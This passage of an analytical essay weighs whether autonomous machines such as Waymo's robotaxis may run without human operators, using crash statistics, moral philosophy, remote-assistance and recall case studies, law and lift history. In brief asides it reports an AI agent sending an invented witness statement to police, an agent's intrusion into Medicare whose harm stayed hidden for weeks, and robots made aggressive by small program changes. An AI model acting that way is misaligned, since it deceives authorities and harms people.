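A driverless taxi's passengers have chosen to ride in it, and its owner earns money from the trip, but a cyclist beside it has neither chosen the ride nor profited from it. If the cars protected passengers by endangering cyclists, a fall in total injuries would be a poor justification for the cyclists' injuries.

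People outside Waymo's cars also appear to benefit. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. If those figures are right, a cyclist who couldn't know in advance who would be hit had good reason to welcome the cars.

The people who help develop the cars may fare worse. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation that found that dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered injuries in a single year, mostly from sudden braking. Their sprains and whiplash are part of the harm done in developing driverless cars, but a count of crashes in driverless operation leaves them out.

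Even if everyone's risk falls, driverless cars will injure some people whom human drivers would not have injured. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people in a city and driverless cars injure 20. Some of the 20 might not have been among the 100, because the cars make different mistakes from human drivers. The injured people know who they are, but most of the people who escaped injury will never know it. An injured person might fairly accept the lower risk as a reason to allow the cars on the road, but it does not justify refusing compensation or leaving the fault unfixed.

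### The same car with a good supervisor

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. A city could also lower speed limits or run more buses. Waymo has a more immediate option: it could keep the autonomous system and put a good supervisor in the car.

A system can be safer than a human driver but less safe than the same system with someone watching it. If a supervisor could prevent a quarter of the crashes that Waymo's cars have without one, the rate would fall from 1.28 to 0.96 crashes per million miles. Removing the supervisor would then increase harm, even though the cars would be far safer than an ordinary driver with or without one.

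Nobody has published good evidence of how much an operator's absence affects overall harm. IIHS classified 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes as supervised, but companies don't have to report their supervised miles, so the supervised crash rate can't be calculated. Even with the mileage, comparing supervised and unsupervised crash rates could mislead, because companies tend to use supervisors when their cars are new to a city or running untried software.

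California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report each time a safety driver takes control of a test car because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025. The reports show that safety drivers intervene, but not how many crashes they prevent, because a car might have braked by itself a moment later, or the driver's sudden swerve might have caused a crash.

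The Tempe crash shows how little a bored supervisor may add. Supervision also becomes less worthwhile as a system improves. If a system has 1.28 crashes per million miles and supervisors prevent a quarter of them, they prevent one crash every 3.1 million miles. At an average of 12 miles per hour, that takes about 260,000 hours, or 130 people working full time for a year. Most of the crashes prevented would be minor. The city could probably save more people by spending the same money on safer crossings.

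On these numbers, it would be hard to justify putting a supervisor in every Waymo taxi. A supervisor could be justified for a new system with ten times as many faults, or for one whose rare failures could kill hundreds of people.

### Why the result does not carry over to weapons and AI agents

Quartz reports that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because its taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. A taxi that does well in Phoenix may do badly on a snowy mountain road, so the data may not apply even to other driverless cars, let alone to machines that do other jobs.

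An autonomous weapon operates where an enemy is trying to deceive it. Its purpose is to cause harm, so fewer injuries alone would not show that it had performed well. It may have missed its legitimate targets and killed only civilians. Armies are also unlikely to publish the equivalent of crashes per million miles.

AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure. An hour of summarising reports cannot be compared with an hour of managing a company's payments, and there is often no human record to compare either with. Harm can also stay hidden, as it did for weeks in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. If people discovered all the harm done by a human clerk but only a tenth of the harm done by an agent, an agent that did twice as much harm as the clerk would appear to do a fifth as much.

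A driverless taxi can usually reduce the danger by stopping, although the Wuhan blockage shows that stopping can cause problems too. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than before. Waymo's results show that a machine with no operator present can outperform the people it replaces, but they don't show which other machines can do the same.

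### Whether presence matters apart from the harm it prevents

Even if conclusive evidence showed that a machine injured fewer people on its own than it would under any operator or supervisor, people would still disagree about whether its use needed further justification.

One view, which we can call the *prevention view*, is that a person's presence matters only for the harm it prevents. An operator is a safety device, like a brake, and nothing is lost when a better one replaces it. On the *response view*, anyone exposed to a danger has a claim that somebody be able to respond to them by noticing them, hearing them shout and stopping. An unattended machine may leave that claim unmet even if it lowers their risk.

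The response view has some appeal outside traffic. If a hospital replaced its night nurses with a monitoring system that detected emergencies more reliably, fewer patients would die, but a frightened patient who called out at night would get no answer from a person. Many people would think the hospital had taken something from that patient, though they might also think the saved lives were worth it. Some philosophers add that decisions about whom to endanger should rest with someone who understands what is at stake and cares about getting it right, whereas a car can follow a rule against hitting people without caring about anyone.

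The people who have a claim to a response are also the people who get hurt, which is a difficulty for the response view. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes over 270 million miles, and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. Requiring a human driver in each car would have meant roughly 841 more injury crashes. It is hard to believe that pedestrians would choose this to have somebody there to respond.

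A similar conflict arises over justice for victims. One society might have more injuries, each with a culprit whom the victims could blame and a court could punish, while another had far fewer injuries but often no culprit. If the injuries were equal, the first society would be better because it could put wrongs right. But accepting more injuries to have culprits would be perverse, since the point of blaming people who hurt others is that nobody should be hurt.

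The same reasoning limits the response view without refuting it. A claim to a response can hardly outweigh hundreds of injuries, but it may decide between two machines that are about equally safe, or require a deployer to provide some way of reaching a person when this costs little. The prevention view would allow the deployer to remove an emergency call button that had never prevented an injury, but the response view would not, because the button also lets a trapped passenger talk to someone. In most cases this difference is about as small as the loss of mercy in the perfect spring gun case.

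### Whose attitude to risk a machine should follow

Counting injuries also doesn't settle how a machine should act when its options carry different risks. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) calls one form of this question the *moral proxy problem*. If a machine is not a moral agent, it makes decisions on behalf of people, and it matters which people. They might be what she calls *low-level agents*, such as a car's user or the driver it replaces, or *high-level agents*, such as the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of cars will behave.

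Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a *risk-neutral* agent, who looks only at the average, would take it. A *risk-averse* agent might prefer the certain rescue. Thoma thinks many people would make that choice, and that it is neither irrational nor immoral.

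Suppose that somebody must set a policy for 100 such choices. Always gambling saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for always choosing the certain rescue, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Caution that seemed reasonable in a single case therefore saves about 50 fewer people on average when it becomes the policy.

Her driving example has the same structure. A self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside, while a car carrying two people comes up behind it in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, however, staying would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200.

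Designers usually build machines to be risk-neutral, which Thoma sees as a tacit choice to act for high-level agents, such as governments and companies, rather than low-level agents, such as individual users. Acting for low-level agents respects reasonable disagreement about risk, perhaps by letting users choose a setting, and does not make them answer for choices they would have rejected. But it can also lead to more deaths in total. Acting for high-level agents avoids this but gives them control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma does not think a designer can satisfy both, because the same car would sometimes have to act differently for each.

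Human drivers respond to emergencies according to their own attitudes to risk, but a company that removes its drivers has to choose one attitude for the whole fleet. This favours the high-level perspective, because the designers are deciding thousands of cases together and it would be odd for them to ignore the total harm.

But Thoma's calculations assume that the cases are independent and the probabilities correct, and a fault shared by every car can violate both assumptions. Suppose the software underestimates the danger of changing lanes, and the true chance of killing the two people is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Always changing lanes would then kill 400 people on average instead of 200, which is worse than staying. Repeating the choice over many cases averages out chance variation, which makes the extra deaths from a shared error more certain. Risk neutrality is therefore safest where designers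 have good reason to trust their estimates, and they may have reason to make a fleet more cautious when it has just entered a new city.

The stumbling pedestrian would want the car to change lanes, while the two people in the other car would want it to stay. None of the three uses the car, bought it or designed its software. Thoma includes regulators among her high-level agents, and all three people have a reason to prefer a regulator's choice to the manufacturer's, because a regulator has to answer to people who aren't customers.

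## What can stand in for an operator

A regulator who lets a machine run without an operator has to decide what will do the operator's work. Deployers rely mainly on five substitutes: ethical capacities in the machine, an automatic stop, remote assistance, limits on what the machine may do, and records used to correct problems afterwards. A fair test of each is whether it meets the conditions that make an operator's presence effective, from perceiving a danger to being willing to act on it.

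### Ethical capacities in the machine

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen argue that machines that act alone need some ability to handle moral questions. Designers can settle a question in advance only if they foresee it. A machine with more freedom encounters more situations that nobody foresaw, and it has to deal with them itself if no operator is there.

Wallach and Allen classify machines by their autonomy and their sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A gun with a childproof safety catch has neither, though its design reflects its makers' values. Wallach and Allen call this *operational morality*, because the designers and users make all the moral decisions. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but almost no moral sensitivity. For machines that act alone, they want *functional morality*, the ability to detect morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. This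 does not require consciousness or free will.

In *Robot Be Good* (2010), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson describe a small robot they programmed to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot weighs the harm of a missed dose, the good the medicine would do and the patient's right to decide. It then accepts the refusal, reminds the patient later or alerts a doctor, so much of its ethical ability lies in deciding when to involve a person.

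Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that machines need such abilities. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Corti, one of their examples, is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the person answering when the caller may be describing a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but a person makes the final decision. A therapy dog also does morally important work without reasoning about ethics. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should make machines safe. They also argue that nobody should develop moral machines commercially until advocates give better reasons for them.

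The researchers who reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* also disagree with one another. Fabio Fossa argues that whether a machine has a moral role depends on its task. If a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, giving it to an unsupervised machine means handing over that judgement too. The Corti example does not refute this, since a person is still there to decide. Ben Byford adds that in driving and share trading, decisions come too fast for people to make.

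Other contributors want narrow limits on moral reasoning by machines. Adam Poulsen would let care robots adapt to a patient's values, but only in situations specified in advance, and he would keep moral reasoning out of surgical robots because it could interfere with the operation. The Andersons would keep people involved wherever there is no agreement about what is right. Alan Winfield studies ethical robots as a scientific question and is sceptical about using them in the real world.

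Winfield's own experiments give some grounds for caution, even when a robot has a good rule to follow. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), he, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu gave a small robot a rule to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from entering a danger zone. It could reliably head off one robot, but with two in danger at once it kept switching between them, and in 14 of 33 trials it did not act in time to save either.

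A machine that can work out how to help people can also work out how to harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed in three experiments that small changes to an ethical robot's program made it compete with a person or behave aggressively. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) list such corruption among four risks in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*:

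- an ethical machine may fail, or somebody may turn it to bad ends;
- it may impose one set of values on people who reasonably hold others;
- its makers may create something with moral claims of its own, such as a claim not to suffer;
- people who rely on it may lose the habit of taking moral responsibility themselves.

Building a medicine reminder seems unlikely to create a being that can suffer. The risk to people's own responsibility is more immediate, because people already watch machines less carefully as the machines become more reliable.

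Ethical capacities would have done little to prevent the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco, because they would not have corrected the cars' errors of recognition. Uber's car never identified the woman as a pedestrian, and Cruise's car misread its collision with another pedestrian. Ethical capacities could do more to prevent wrongdoing. An AI agent that recognised an invented witness statement as a lie could have refused to send it to the Philadelphia police.

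Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that cutting off the agent's access to live websites achieved the same result without giving it any ethical capacities. That works for an agent that only needs to be tested. An agent whose job is to fill in forms for its owner must be able to send them, so it has to distinguish true statements from false ones. The case for ethical capacities is therefore strongest where a simple restriction would also stop the machine from doing its job.

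### An automatic stop

Stopping requires much less understanding than moral judgement does. The limiter on a boiler cuts off the burner at a set pressure, whatever the cause, and the boiler soon becomes less dangerous. A car, however, may become more dangerous when it stops, because other vehicles are still moving around it.

In 2026, 100 or more of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the road in Wuhan. A stationary taxi cannot run anybody over, but drivers behind it have to notice it and brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 85 feet to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 300 feet from 60. At the higher speed, a driver could easily hit a taxi that has stopped just beyond a bend. The taxi's passengers must either stay in the car or walk through the traffic.

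Stopped cars can also harm people who are nowhere near them. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo taxis stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the taxis by hand.

When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. This typically means pulling off to the side of the road, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven self-driving companies by US Senator Markey's office. But to pull over, a car needs working sensors, a correct map and a free space. Even a manoeuvre meant to reach safety can injure somebody, as when Cruise's car dragged the woman while trying to pull over.

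The value of an automatic stop depends on where the machine is. A delivery robot can usually stop on a pavement without much danger, but a car on a level crossing should drive off the crossing first, and an aircraft must land before it can stop. The deployer of a fleet also has to plan for many machines stopping at once. With cars, the deployer could reduce the danger by giving each one enough independent power and sensing to reach the kerb, and by giving firefighters a way to move any that don't.

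### Remote assistance

A stranded car can request remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff do not continuously watch any car and that the driving system may reject their responses.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 workers on duty at any time to help 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker was on duty. This arrangement can work only because the cars seldom need help. If 1,000 cars requested help at once, for example in a power cut, and each request took two minutes, the last car would wait almost half an hour.

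Remote workers' powers vary too. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special Waymo team in the United States can move a stopped car. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, wrote in a letter published by Senator Markey's office that its design allows remote staff to give only information and advice. At Apollo Go, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, remote operators can drive the cars, but this is little help when a hundred stop together or when the fault has cut the connection.

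All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how much the cars depend on people. The companies did disclose some connection delays. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no one has established a limit for staff who advise the car rather than drive it. A car moving at 25 miles per hour travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds, but the delay is usually acceptable when the car has stopped to request advice.

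#### The question at the school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. One of these failures is a good test of remote assistance, because the car was standing still and needed an answer to only one question.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then a worker in Novi,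 Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The worker had the authority to answer and, as far as anyone has established, enough time. The worker misperceived or misunderstood the situation, though the NTSB has not yet determined why. Senator Markey's office asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow. A missing licence is an unlikely explanation, because the Waymo staff without US licences work abroad.

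The companies had assured Senator Markey's office that their cars would reject dangerous advice. But a car requests help because its software is uncertain what to do, so it may be unable to detect that the advice is wrong.

Federal documents establish that a remote worker played a part in this one violation, but not that remote staff contributed to the earlier violations that led Waymo to recall its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's explanation, attributes the earlier violations to the software and does not mention remote staff.

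Remote staff did better after an accident later that January, when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car braked from 17 miles per hour and stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. Cruise's staff had apparently made no such call in San Francisco. A remote worker can seldom prevent a collision that develops in a second or two, but can do part of what a driver would do afterwards.

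### Limits on place, time, speed and force

A limit on a machine's speed or force protects people even if nobody notices the danger. If a delivery robot never goes faster than walking pace, a child who runs in front of it is safer even when its cameras fail. Halving a vehicle's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. A robot arm that shares a bench with workers can have motors too weak to break a finger.

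Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, one of them while a pupil was still crossing. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had complied with the district's request. Waymo had not, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said it would not suspend the service.

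Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that software updates had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars, and Education Week (2026) reports that some other videos also show human drivers passing school buses. If Waymo had suspended its service, some of its customers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often and might have behaved no better around school buses.

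But the January violation took place at 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid, so the limit would have prevented it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend cars that it knows are breaking traffic law, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Using safety drivers only during school hours would have kept the service running and cost much less than supervising every journey. A driver who knew to watch for school buses would also have had a more definite task than the operator in Tempe.

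Waymo has accepted other limits. HeadTopics reports that the company stopped using flood-prone roads after an empty taxi drove into deep water in San Antonio, and restricted motorway driving after its cars entered closed roadworks. Regulators can also impose limits. California barred Waymo from the state's motorways in November 2026 after further cases of this kind, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report.

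Each of these limits followed an incident. A deployer can set a narrow limit in advance only if it has thought of the danger. A broad limit, such as a low top speed, can protect against dangers the deployer hasn't thought of. But broad limits also reduce a system's usefulness the most, since a taxi that never exceeded 10 miles per hour would have few customers.

### Records and correction afterwards

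If nobody can stop a harm, the deployer can at least learn from it. Driverless cars are unusually well suited to this, because they record what they do and cars in a fleet run the same software. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how well this works in practice.

The fault arose from software meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

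Waymo's monitoring found what the company later identified as the first case on 22 September. Outsiders also recorded incidents. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and Education Week reports that the Austin and Atlanta districts passed their evidence to the police, who fined Waymo. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says a video from Atlanta showing children getting off a bus prompted the first federal inquiry, which opened on 17 October according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

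Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent its cars new software to correct a fault, so none had to visit a garage. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after the update was complete. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The violations continued. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March, in addition to the one on 12 January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

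The update may have worked even if most incidents came after it, because there was much more time for incidents afterwards. Suppose the reports cover about eight school weeks before the update and 36 after, with one incident a week at first. If the update prevented three-quarters of incidents, there would be eight before it and nine after. But if nearly all the later incidents happened by the end of March, they fell within about 15 school weeks, and the update prevented at most about half. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

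Some of the later violations may also have happened because a remote worker gave the wrong answer. The update could not prevent that, because it changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against standing still.

Correction works best when mistakes are frequent, visible and minor. Waymo had many chances to learn from its cars' behaviour before any of them hit a child beside a bus. A deployer cannot reasonably plan to learn from the first failure if that failure could kill hundreds of people. Records help only if somebody reads them soon enough, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare intrusion showed.

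### What the law requires before a machine may run alone

For journeys with no user in charge, Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* relies on a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had recommended that licence applicants show good repute, sound finances, suitable premises in Great Britain and professional competence.

The Act became law in May 2024, but these provisions take effect only when ministers bring them into force. Ministers also have to write the detailed licensing rules, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that it would bring forward to spring 2026 a separate permit system for small commercial services resembling taxis and buses.

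The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for the machine itself. It covers products such as farm robots and warehouse vehicles and largely leaves road vehicles to other laws. Autonomous mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a *supervisory function*, which lets a person at a distance receive information and alerts and give a few orders:

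- the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state;
- the supervisor can give these orders only when able to see the machine's working area, directly or through a device, and when its protective devices are working;
- the machine must warn the supervisor of dangers that require intervention;
- the machine cannot operate unless the supervisory function is active.

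The requirement to see the area first would have helped in Tokyo in 2021, when a dispatcher restored power to a driverless train without knowing that it had derailed. The final requirement resembles a dead man's control, except that it depends on a working connection instead of a hand on a lever. But the Regulation defines the supervision as "non-permanent", so the function can be active while the supervisor is looking at something else.

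The European Regulation therefore adds protection that does not depend on the supervisor. An autonomous mobile machine must work inside an enclosed area, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or do both. The British system leaves more to the licence-holder and the regulator. This suits roads, which cannot be fenced off, but it makes the quality of the licensing rules very important. Neither system guarantees that a person will be effectively present.

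### How lifts lost their attendants

People now ride in lifts without wondering who is operating them. For decades, large buildings employed attendants to open and shut the doors, control the speed and stop the car level with the floor. Push-button lifts existed in the 1890s, mostly in small buildings, but many passengers distrusted them.

In September 1945, lift operators, doormen and other building workers in New York went on strike, and many office workers could not reach their desks. The strike gave building owners a strong reason to do without attendants. In 1950 the manufacturer Otis installed a system in a Dallas office building that could run a group of lifts without attendants. NPR's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015) describes early passengers who walked into an automatic lift, saw nobody and walked out. The industry reassured passengers with advertisements,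 recorded voices, a telephone and a large red stop button.

Most of the protection was less visible. In 1854, Elisha Otis had demonstrated a lift brake that gripped the guide rails if the rope failed. Electrical interlocks later kept a lift from moving until its doors were shut, and kept the doors on each floor locked unless the car was there. The European standard EN 81-20 limits the force of closing doors to 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram suitcase. Inspectors check the equipment regularly, and a trapped passenger can call for help.

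So the lift relies on four of the five substitutes: an automatic stop, limits, remote assistance and records. It doesn't need ethical capacities, because the shaft prevents nearly every situation that would call for judgement. Stopping is usually safe because nothing can come up behind the lift. Fire is an exception, since a lift stopped between floors can trap people in smoke. Many lifts therefore travel to a safe floor and open their doors when a fire alarm sounds.

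Public acceptance is only partial evidence of safety. A stop button may have calmed passengers more than it protected them, and many modern lifts no longer have one that passengers can use. When lifts were automated, the brake and the interlocks replaced the attendant's protection against accidents but not against other passengers. Oscar Newman's *Defensible Space* (1972), a study of crime in New York's public housing, identified lifts as a common place for robbery, because an attacker could be alone with a victim behind closed doors.

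Driverless taxis can copy the telephone, the inspections and some of the limits used for lifts. But they don't run in a shaft, so they need much better perception than a lift does, and their designers cannot assume that stopping is safe.

### Combining the substitutes

A deployer can use one substitute to cover another's weakness only if the two do not fail together. A car that stops when it loses its connection also loses the remote worker who might have directed it to a place to stop. Ethical capacities that rely on the car's main cameras lose their input when those cameras fail. In Yokohama, a single broken cable both sent the train backwards and disabled the device that should have detected the problem.

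| | Perceives the danger? | Understands it? | Acts in time? | Has the means and authority? | Has the will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethical capacities** | Only through the machine's own sensors | Sometimes, but less reliably in unfamiliar situations | Often, unless it wavers between options | Yes, within the machine's controls | It has no temptations, but a fault or an attacker can change its aims |
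| **Automatic stop** | Only what it measures | No | Usually | It can stop the machine, which may not be the safest action | It needs none |
| **Remote assistance** | Usually only after the machine asks or raises an alert | Often, but the worker can be mistaken | Seldom in a sudden emergency; often once the machine has stopped | Varies from advice to driving | Usually, though workers can be tired or overloaded |
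| **Limits** | They need no perception at the time | The deployer must have understood the danger beforehand | Yes, because they apply before it arises | Only over what they restrict | The deployer must accept the cost |
| **Records and correction** | Only if somebody reads the records or reports the harm | Often, after investigation | Too late for the first victim, but perhaps in time for others | Strong, if one update reaches every machine | Depends on the deployer and the regulator |
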